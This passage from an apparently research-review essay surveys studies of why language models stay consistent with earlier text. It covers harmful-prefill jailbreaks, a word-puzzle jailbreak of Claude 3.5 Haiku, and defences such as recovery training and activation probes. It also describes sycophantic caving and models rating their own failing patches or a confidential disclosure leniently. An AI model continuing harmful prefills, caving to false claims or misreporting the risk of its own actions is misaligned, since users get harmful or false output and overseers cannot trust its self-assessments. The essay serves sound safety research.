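It is less clear why this worked on Claude. The researchers had no direct access to the model, so they imitated the marker by sending a second, one-word assistant message. According to its API documentation, Anthropic combines consecutive assistant messages into one turn. If it already did so at the time of the experiment, Claude received a stray word in the middle of an answer instead of a real boundary between turns.

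The results on downloadable models don't have this problem. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, as the lowest and highest rates across the four sets of requests. Qi and colleagues devised recovery training, which teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

| Defence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
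| Marker for a new assistant turn | 79.2–93.6% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Probe at the marker | 99.7–100% |

The probe reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and predicts whether the text so far is harmful. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% even on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the marker. Probes that read activations at the last token of the unfinished answer were consistently less accurate. The model's activations therefore encode that the answer is harmful, but most clearly at the point where a refusal would normally begin.

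The probe also caught harmful answers that other models had written, which suggests it had not just learned to recognise the style of the misaligned GPT model that produced all its harmful training examples. Four attacks that manipulate the user's request succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 76.5% of the time on average without the probe and 2.0% of the time with it.

So the model can still refuse after the prefill, but it doesn't do so when it simply continues the answer. In the snowballing experiments in the previous section, models similarly rejected their own false claims when they saw them in a new session. Here the model refused within the same session, with the harmful text still visible. This is some evidence against the view that models favour text because it is their own. The harmful text belonged to the assistant both before and after the marker was inserted, but the model kept adding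 to it only before. Position within the answer seems to matter more than authorship, although *Any-Depth Alignment* had no condition that attributed the same text to someone else.

A prefill's influence does not depend on safety training. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found the same effect in base models with no safety training, though only in small ones with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

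### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could observe the pressure to continue inside a model. Without any prefilled text, a word puzzle tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out the name of a weapon before the model recognised the request. The model then started to give instructions, finished its sentence, and began the next one with a refusal.

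The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts or functions, and traced how these influenced one another. Features for correct grammar and self-consistency pushed the model to complete the sentence it had begun, even when it had already detected that it should refuse. Once the sentence was complete, that pressure ended and the model refused.

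This is more direct evidence of competing tendencies than a refusal rate. But it comes from one prompt and one model, and Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some of the mechanisms the method shows may also be artefacts of the tools.

The same pressure can keep a refusal going. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a user asking Claude 3.5 Haiku how to detect a bomb, with the last word spelled as separate letters. The model began to refuse this harmless question, then completed the sentence as if the user had asked how to make a bomb. According to their analysis, the model had started a sentence about something it does not do, and making a bomb fitted that sentence better than detecting one. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the model wrote "bomb detection" instead. Chen and Lindsey present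 this as preliminary, but it fits what Qi and colleagues saw in base models. The pressure pushes a model towards whatever its opening words imply, whether that is a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal.

The need to finish a sentence cannot explain the results of *Any-Depth Alignment*, though. A harmful text of 2,500 tokens contains many sentences, and the 50 tokens that the researchers examined will often have included the end of one. If the model had continued only to finish its sentence, it should have refused far more often than it did. Finishing a sentence can delay a refusal by a few words, but something else must keep the model going from one sentence to the next. A half-finished list of instructions might have that effect, since the first three steps make a fourth very likely.

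### A gap in the training?

Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that training doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write training examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it, because that would be an unnatural way to write. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, since it scores only what the model produces. A model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it never receives a penalty for continuing one.

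On this reading, the model completes the forged note because nobody taught it to stop halfway, and explaining the failure doesn't require a general drive for consistency. The problem resembles exposure bias, in which a model gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Here, good behaviour causes the lack of practice, because the better a model is at refusing, the less it learns about what to do when a refusal fails.

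If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to give the refusal. The refusal came at the start half the time, as usual, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in mid-sentence. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

This small addition cut the share of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training had changed more than the opening of the answer. On a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

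A deeply rooted drive for consistency would presumably have been harder to train away. But the result doesn't rule one out, because training can override a tendency in one setting and leave it in place elsewhere.

Recovery training generalized beyond its examples, which covered only the first hundred tokens of an answer, though the protection weakened as the prefill grew. After a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B with recovery training still refused about half the time, whereas the same model without it almost never did.

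The protection was also fragile. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the recovery-trained model for 50 more steps on ordinary, harmless instructions, its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill dropped from 90% to 10%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between training to follow instructions, which favours smooth continuations, and recovery training, which favours an abrupt stop. If they are right, ordinary instruction training adds to the pressure to continue.

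A gap in safety training and a pressure to continue can therefore both be present. The gap explains why nothing stops the harmful answer, and text prediction explains why the model writes more of it rather than something else. The two explanations still lead to different predictions about other failures. If models have a general drive for consistency, teaching them to abandon a harmful opening should also make them quicker to abandon a wrong calculation. If the cause is a gap in safety training, each kind of recovery may need its own training examples.

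### Closing off prefill

A company that runs its own model can reject prefilled requests, as Anthropic does on its recent models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilled requests to either of these models also return an error. For developers who used prefill to control the format of a reply, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, a setting that makes the model follow a given format, or instructions in the system prompt.

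Rejecting prefill does not protect downloadable models, and it doesn't stop a model from starting an answer it would usually refuse, either by chance or because the request misleads it, as happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the puzzle.

The turn marker can serve as a defence in these cases. At regular intervals the software copies the conversation, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the software ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. The probe is faster because the model doesn't have to write anything. It takes about 25 milliseconds per check, whereas a separate safety model needs almost 500 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The probe also raised few false alarms, at most 1.8% on seven standard sets of harmless questions. But someone who runs the model privately can switch off either check, as Zhang,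 Estornell and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training a deeper refusal

Defences built into the model are harder to remove, although further training can undo them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety examples in planned stages. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, the method's total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times that of standard training on preferred and rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the researchers' scale. The model also became more robust to prefill, as we would expect if resistance no longer ends after the opening.

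In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) address a different weakness. They found that refusal in several models depends on a single direction in the activations, and that blocking it is enough to disable refusal. Their method blocks that direction and trains the model to refuse without it, then repeats the process with all the earlier directions blocked, so the model learns several independent ways to refuse. Six attacks that manipulate the user's request succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests.

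Prefill was not among the six attacks, so the low figure may not apply to it. The refusals in the training examples all come at the start of the answer, and a model could have several independent ways to refuse but use none of them partway through an answer. A defense that works against one kind of attack also may not work against another. Recovery training, for example, works well against short prefills but lowered the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks on Gemma-2-9B only from 76.5% to 62.5%.

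In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the model's dependence on its opening words. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants and what harm could result, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply itself. They train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the right decision or, in another version, a reply that a separate model judges safe. Once written, the decision acts as a commitment that the rest of the reply tends to follow. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training.

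They tested the method on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Llama-3.1-8B's average safety score rose from 59.9% to 90–93%, depending on the version, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 46.1% to 88–93%. The instruction to assess and decide first raised Llama's score only to 60–66% without the training, so most of its gain came from the training. Both models also refused more harmless requests. On a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of needless refusals rose from 10% to 20–22%, and Qwen's from 7% to 17–26%.

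*ShallowDefend* did not test prefill either. Its protection relies on the model writing its own opening, which is what prefill prevents.

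## Does a model favour its own earlier words?

A model that can see its earlier answer is less likely to change it. To test whether this depends on the answer being the model's own, researchers keep the answer the same and change who seems to have given it.

### The same answer from a different author

Kumaran and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 12B two possible latitudes for a city in each of 2,000 questions, and the model usually picked the right one. A second message then asked for a final answer. In half of the versions, the transcript still showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The second message also reported advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model with a supposed accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was replaced by "xx".

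Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible, a difference of 19.4 percentage points.

Most of the 19.4 points come from resistance to contrary advice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Without disagreement, it never changed a visible answer. It hardly ever changed a hidden one when the adviser agreed, so the averages imply that it changed roughly 12% of hidden answers when it got no advice.

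The condition without advice is the cleanest test because nothing new happens between the two answers. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. With the first answer hidden, its final confidence almost exactly matched an ideal reasoner's. With the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma gave its first answer immediately, without written reasoning, so the whole increase counts as commitment pressure and is a simple case of choice-supportive bias.

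The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. Gemma now changed it 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. In terms of repeated answers, the three comparisons are:

$$\text{effect of showing its own answer} = 86.9 - 67.5 = 19.4$$

$$\text{effect of showing another model's answer} = 66.8 - 68.7 = -1.9$$

$$\text{authorship effect} = 86.9 - 66.8 = 20.1$$

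The effect of about minus 2 points is not statistically different from zero. The same letter in the same conversation influenced Gemma only when it appeared to be Gemma's own, which is the best evidence so far that authorship matters.

However, besides attributing the first answer to another model, the new prompt said that model's accuracy was unknown, while still giving the adviser's accuracy as a percentage. That is a reason to discount the first answer, whoever gave it. The unknown accuracy doesn't fully explain the result, because an answer from a similar model should still carry some weight, and Gemma gave it none. A fairer test would also have told Gemma that the accuracy of its own first answer was unknown.

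Seeing the first answer also reduced changes of mind in larger models, by 16.7 points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. But Kumaran and colleagues report the test with a different author only for the 12-billion-parameter model, so authorship may matter less in the others.

### Is it just copying?

Gemma might have repeated its visible answer without using the question again. To check this, the researchers gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was clearly still using the question.

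But it also kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. That average includes trials in which the adviser endorsed the wrong answer, so keeping it was sometimes more reasonable than it sounds. The test rules out blind copying, but a weaker tendency to repeat itself could still matter when the model is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to what is in the context than to what they remember from training. Gemma had to recall the latitudes from training, while its first answer was in the context. Kumaran and colleagues therefore put a list of 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible, 17.2% of the time against 33.2% when it was hidden. The effect of 16.0 points is a little smaller than the original 19.4, and the paper is inconsistent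 about whether that difference is significant.

The attribution test is better evidence against both explanations than either of these controls is. Another model's answer is just as easy to copy and is also part of the context, but it had no effect.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiments also found that Gemma gave way too easily. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its original answer should become

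$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall 17 points to $0.24/0.38$, or 63%, and it should keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its average change in confidence after disagreement was 2.58 times this ideal. In the example, its confidence would fall 43 points to 37%, so it would switch. Gemma gave agreeing advice only slightly too much weight, at 1.1 times the ideal. The ratios for disagreement were 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o.

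On questions with two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is no better than chance, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still changed its answer more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Gemma still overweighted disagreement when it could see its own answer, by a factor of 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost in confidence that comes from seeing it. GPT-4o showed both tendencies, almost always keeping a visible answer when it received no advice but usually changing it when the adviser disagreed. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its visible answers and 35.2% of its hidden ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of its visible answers and 87.9% of its hidden ones.

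This may be why stated authorship has the opposite effect in debates between models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had several copies of one model answer a question. Each copy then saw its own answer next to another copy's and answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often a copy kept its own and how often it adopted the other. Since all the copies are equally reliable, these rates should be the same on average.

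Most of the models the researchers tested leaned towards the other copy's answer over their own, although Mistral-7B favoured its own answers on mathematical word problems. On a broad set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. When the researchers removed the labels that marked the answers as the model's own or a peer's, the gap shrank to 2 points.

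The gap is far larger than the slight lean towards another model's answer that an ideal reasoner might show. But the peer in this comparison always disagrees, and the model can identify the objection only from the labels. The result therefore fits the idea that models overweight disagreement, but it doesn't show that they ignore their own answers when nobody objects.

### The self-correction blind spot

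In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct their own errors as readily as a user's. In the simplest questions, the model is asked for 1 + 1 and the transcript contains the answer 3. Tsui put this error either in the user's message, so that the model replied to it, or in the assistant's turn, so that the model continued from it. The rest of the text was identical. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to correct it in its own turn.

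The self-correction blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

It averaged 64.5% across 14 downloadable models that do not write extended reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy on the benchmark's three sets of questions. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

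| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real model output | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can look large even when a model can barely do the task. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own turn, which is a blind spot of 89% but a difference of only 16 percentage points.

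Part of the gap also has a cause other than the model favouring its own words. When a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model has to reply. When the same sentence appears in the model's own turn, the answer looks complete and the model can stop. The benchmark therefore compares replying to a user with adding to an answer that already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the turn, and claims an effect of role rather than authorship.

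Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The error and the new word were both in the assistant's turn, so the apparent authorship hadn't changed. Ownership alone therefore can't explain why a model fails to correct its own errors. As with the turn marker in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the model already had the ability, and a small change at the right point in the text was enough to elicit it.

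"Wait" is also a strong hint, since writers usually use it this way just before they correct something. A model might be just as likely to "correct" a right answer after seeing it. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it cannot test this.

To look for a cause inside the models, Tsui calculated the average difference between their activations at the last token of an error in the two positions. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed errors in its own turn raised its accuracy on the school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. When the subtraction was stronger, the model occasionally wrote the header of a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own words had been a message from a user.

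So the model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. It is only part of the explanation, because accuracy stayed well below the 65.2% that the model reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism, because it restored much of the model's ability to correct itself while barely moving the activations in the direction that Tsui had found.

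Training data is a likely source of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to train chat models. The typical example contained none in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though almost none were about mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qi and colleagues blamed a similar gap in training for harmful prefills.

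Most of a model's everyday mistakes have a different cause. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, and may have been unable to correct the rest. The 64.5% figure applies to errors that someone else inserted, many of them easy to spot, so it does not measure the share of a model's own mistakes that it could fix if it saw them as someone else's.

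### Moving the error to another speaker

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's written reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they first repeated the step word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. With the most effective source, models explicitly rejected the error significantly more often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems. The increases in those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

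This apparently large authorship effect comes from an uneven comparison. The versions with a new speaker contain the false claim twice, and the second copy stands alone right before the request to check, which would draw attention to it under any label. The researchers tested this on one model by setting the copy apart with brackets or tags that named no speaker. That alone produced part of the increase, and naming a speaker added more.

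The apparent source of an error also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning. It rejected 60.0% when the error came back as a user's message and 86.7% when it came from memory, but only 3.3% when it came from a tool. Authorship can't explain the differences between these three sources, because all of them are external. The model may have learned to trust tools for arithmetic.

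Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so a new label made errors more visible but did not necessarily make answers more accurate. An agent that silently repairs a mistake leaves it uncorrected in its written reasoning, which may mislead a reader, but the mistake has not determined what the agent does next.

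### A mathematical explanation that fails

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to have proved exactly when the blind spot occurs. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's activations $h$ changes from one step to the next, and multiply these changes together over $T$ steps:

$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

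The spectral radius of $F_T$, written $\rho$, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It roughly determines whether a disturbance grows or dies out when $F_T$ acts on it repeatedly. According to the paper, a model has a blind spot if and only if $\rho$ is at least 1, because an internal error then grows until the model can no longer detect it.

The argument depends on treating a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its activations. But Tsui inserted both as text. The model processes the same words in both conditions, and the proof does not show why only one set should behave like a disturbance. It is also unclear why a growing disturbance should be harder to notice than a shrinking one.

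The account of "Wait" has a more basic problem. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a word triggers self-correction if its strength $\kappa$ is above a threshold,

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

but their proof derives the opposite, that $\kappa$ has to be below it. They then reverse the inequality without a valid reason. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set $\rho$ to 0.95, a value at which their own theory says there is no blind spot to remove. For values of 1 or more, where it does predict one, they concede that the threshold is meaningless.

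The reported data do not strengthen the theory. The paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but the individual rates it lists (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. Tsui found the same 64.5% for 14 models. The paper's rate for "Wait", 6.9%, is what remains after reducing 64.5% by Tsui's 89.3%. Neither figure appears to be an independent measurement. The theory therefore gives no good reason to think that the blind spot is mathematically necessary, and the effect of a few thousand training examples suggests that it isn't.

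### Reviewing its own code

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models judge their own work more kindly. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real bugs in open-source software and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5 gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

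The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC. Take one patch that passed its tests and one that failed, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}}).$$

A perfect reviewer scores 1 and random ratings score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 in the same response. Ignoring ties, it ranked the wrong patch first in about 1% of pairs in the new conversation, 8% after the follow-up question, and 11% in the same response.

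The drop in AUROC means that GPT-5 was especially generous to its failing patches, because adding a point to every rating would not change the order of the patches or the AUROC. Lack of skill can't explain the drop, since GPT-5 recognised the same failures when they appeared in a user's message.

In extreme cases in a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had disclosed the document itself. More reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

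Placing a patch in the assistant's turn was usually not enough to produce the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier output, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Comparing two different reviewers isn't ideal, but Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found the inflation concentrated where a model rated code it had written itself. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Some models were lenient toward risky computer actions they had not taken. When essays by others appeared in the model's own turn, seven of the ten models rated them more harshly on average than when the essays came from a user.

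Telling the model who had written a patch hardly affected its ratings. The researchers put the patch in the user's message and said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't say who wrote it. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale.

### Can stated authorship both matter and not matter?

In the latitude experiment, telling Gemma that another model had given an answer removed the entire effect, but when models were told who had written a patch, it made almost no difference. The two experiments changed different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

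In the published prompts of Kumaran and colleagues, only the second user message changes, so the first answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn while the user said that it came from elsewhere. This tested whether a statement can stop a model from treating text in its own turn as its own. Khullar and colleagues put patches in the user's message and varied the statement of who wrote them, which tested whether a statement can make a model treat text in the user's turn as its own. A model might treat text in its own turn as its own unless told otherwise, but ignore a claim that it wrote something in a user's message.

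That would reconcile the results, but other differences between the experiments could explain them too. Gemma only had to repeat or change a single letter, while the reviewers had to judge a long piece of code. Gemma was also told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, but the reviewers were not told this about the patch's author. And the attribution test on latitudes used one fairly small model. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varies the turn, the stated author and the real author independently, using one model and one task, and none of these studies varies all three.

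In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, wrong drafts lowered accuracy even though most came from other models. In the latitude experiment, a visible answer from another model had no such effect on Gemma. The results probably differ because a draft contains worked steps, which a model can follow into the same mistake, whereas the letter "b" contains none. Text can therefore influence a model without seeming to be its own, but that influence may come from the text's content and have little to do with commitment.

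### Recognising words that someone else inserted

If models favour text because they recognise it as their own, they should abandon text more readily when they recognise it as foreign. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with low-stakes questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmful topics would have confounded the results, because a model may reject a harmful prefill for its content without noticing that it is a prefill.

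The researchers wrote 1,527 questions and kept, for each model, those on which it made the same choice in all seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model had rejected or, as a comparison, for the one it had chosen. The text went into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or a complete earlier turn. They counted it as resistance if the model's final choice departed from the inserted position. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier words, and counted it as detection if the model correctly said that some were not its own.

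Detection and resistance rates were almost uncorrelated across models, places and directions ($r = 0.08$). Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. When the inserted text opened its answer, the model continued in line with the text but later identified it as foreign in 28% of cases, and resisted the text but took it for its own in another 12%. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, resistance without detection was more common (28%) than detection without resistance (4%).

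Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference. In every model, the odds of resistance were at least 6.5 times higher when it did. A model that returns to indie games after an opening that praises blockbusters is probably falling back on its usual answer, and may not have noticed that it didn't write the opening.

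This is a problem for the idea that recognition drives commitment pressure. But the detection question may have missed some recognition, because the model had to answer it without reasoning first. When Wang and colleagues used stronger prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. The question also came after the model had continued the text, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the text while writing. When asked only to continue a conversation, models almost never remarked that someone had replaced one of their turns.

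Whether a model identifies work as its own can depend on factors other than who produced it. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to identify a series of coding steps as their own if the steps had solved the problem. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

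## Why does a model give way to a user and then defend the error?

People often use "sycophancy" to describe both a model giving way to a user and the model later defending the error. Only the defence looks like too much consistency, as in the Canberra example, so the two behaviours may have different causes.

### Two events in one conversation

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes an example of Claude 4.5 giving way to a user. The user asked which planet is called the Red Planet, and the model correctly answered Mars. When the user replied that most people disagreed and asked whether it was sure, the model changed its answer to Venus, citing the consensus the user had mentioned. Suppose the user then asks why Venus looks red, and the model explains that the planet's thick clouds scatter red light.

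When the model concedes, the only answer it has committed to in the transcript is "Mars", which is correct, so any commitment pressure favours keeping it. Kumaran and colleagues saw this effect in Gemma. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma gave up its earlier answer much less often if it could see that answer than if the answer was hidden. Something else must therefore overcome this pressure when a model concedes, such as the excessive weight models give to opposing advice.

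When the user asks about the colour of Venus, the model's latest answer now supports the error, but so does the user, who doubted Mars and now takes Venus for granted. The question also presupposes that Venus is red, and most answers accept a question's premise. Only the model's own answer is a commitment, so the story about the clouds is not by itself evidence of commitment pressure.

Many tests of sycophancy measure only whether the model gives way. SycEval, for instance, presents a scripted rebuttal and counts any change of answer as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this mixes justified corrections with caving.

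### Training on approval

The usual explanation for why chat models give way is that developers train them on human approval. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. If people prefer agreement even slightly, the training rewards it thousands of times. According to research summarised in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), both people and preference models give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after wide criticism that it echoed users' sentiments without question.

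Approval training doesn't seem to be necessary, however. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions, each with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate was 46.6%. Random guessing among four options would produce 25%. Two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, are plain text predictors with no training on human ratings. Those two are also weak at such exams, so they may have repeated the user's letter because they had no answer of their own.

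Shapira and colleagues tested whether current models agree with users in order to please them. They told GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence against the explanation that models adjust their answers to their audience, but approval training could still be the cause, because a habit learned from ratings might continue when no rater is present. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

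Shapira and colleagues found that models changed their answers far more often when a false claim was attributed to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when the same claim was presented as the user's own belief. Attributing it to a neutral third party had less influence than attributing it to the user. Much of the models' tendency to give way to users therefore looks like a general tendency to give claims in the context too much weight, with some extra weight for the user.

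The tendency to adopt a user's suggestion is also useful, because it helps a model accept corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct in half of these questions. Opus 5 looked less sycophantic but was also worse at accepting corrections. In smaller, downloadable models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with the user also made the models update less on reliable sources.

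### Where agreement begins inside the model

Llama-3.1-8B processes each token in 32 successive layers, and Wang and colleagues read off the model's preferred answer at each one. Without a user's opinion in the prompt, the model developed a preference for the right answer in the later layers. When the prompt included a wrong opinion, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19.

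Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier cause. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time. If copying a layer restores the right answer, that layer already carried the effect of the opinion. Copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve any answer before layer 17. The opinion was therefore present before retrieval began, and it biased which answer the model retrieved. Switching off a small set of early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

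Mostly the same heads were involved when the model first answered correctly and the user then proposed a different answer. This overlap supports treating the concession separately from commitment, because the mechanism also operates when the model has no earlier answer to abandon or defend.

A bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer and promoted another. The user in the Red Planet conversation named no other planet, so the model may have conceded through this second mechanism. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a matching difference in behaviour. Models often adopted an answer the user supplied, right or wrong. When the user challenged them without supplying an answer, they abandoned correct answers but almost never corrected wrong ones.

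### Sentences that tip the reasoning

A reasoning model may write many sentences before it answers, so it can give way to the user partway through them. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the sentences where this happens. In their test conversations, a user talks about a personal stake or uncertainty for four turns, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

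Their method uses counterfactual rollouts, which are alternative continuations of the same text. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model finish it 20 times and count the correct answers. Then they do the same with the sentence included. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is the resulting drop in accuracy:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

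If 16 of 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 4 of 20 are correct with it, its importance is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is called a sycophantic anchor. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggested that the answer was tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it gave the tsunami as a reason to lean towards the user's suggestion.

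Duszenko's full paper reports over 200,000 rollouts on four reasoning models, three of them distilled (trained to imitate a stronger model's output). An earlier abstract reported more than 10,000 rollouts on one distilled model. The largest model in the full paper has only 8 billion parameters, and all the questions are multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models or open-ended conversations.

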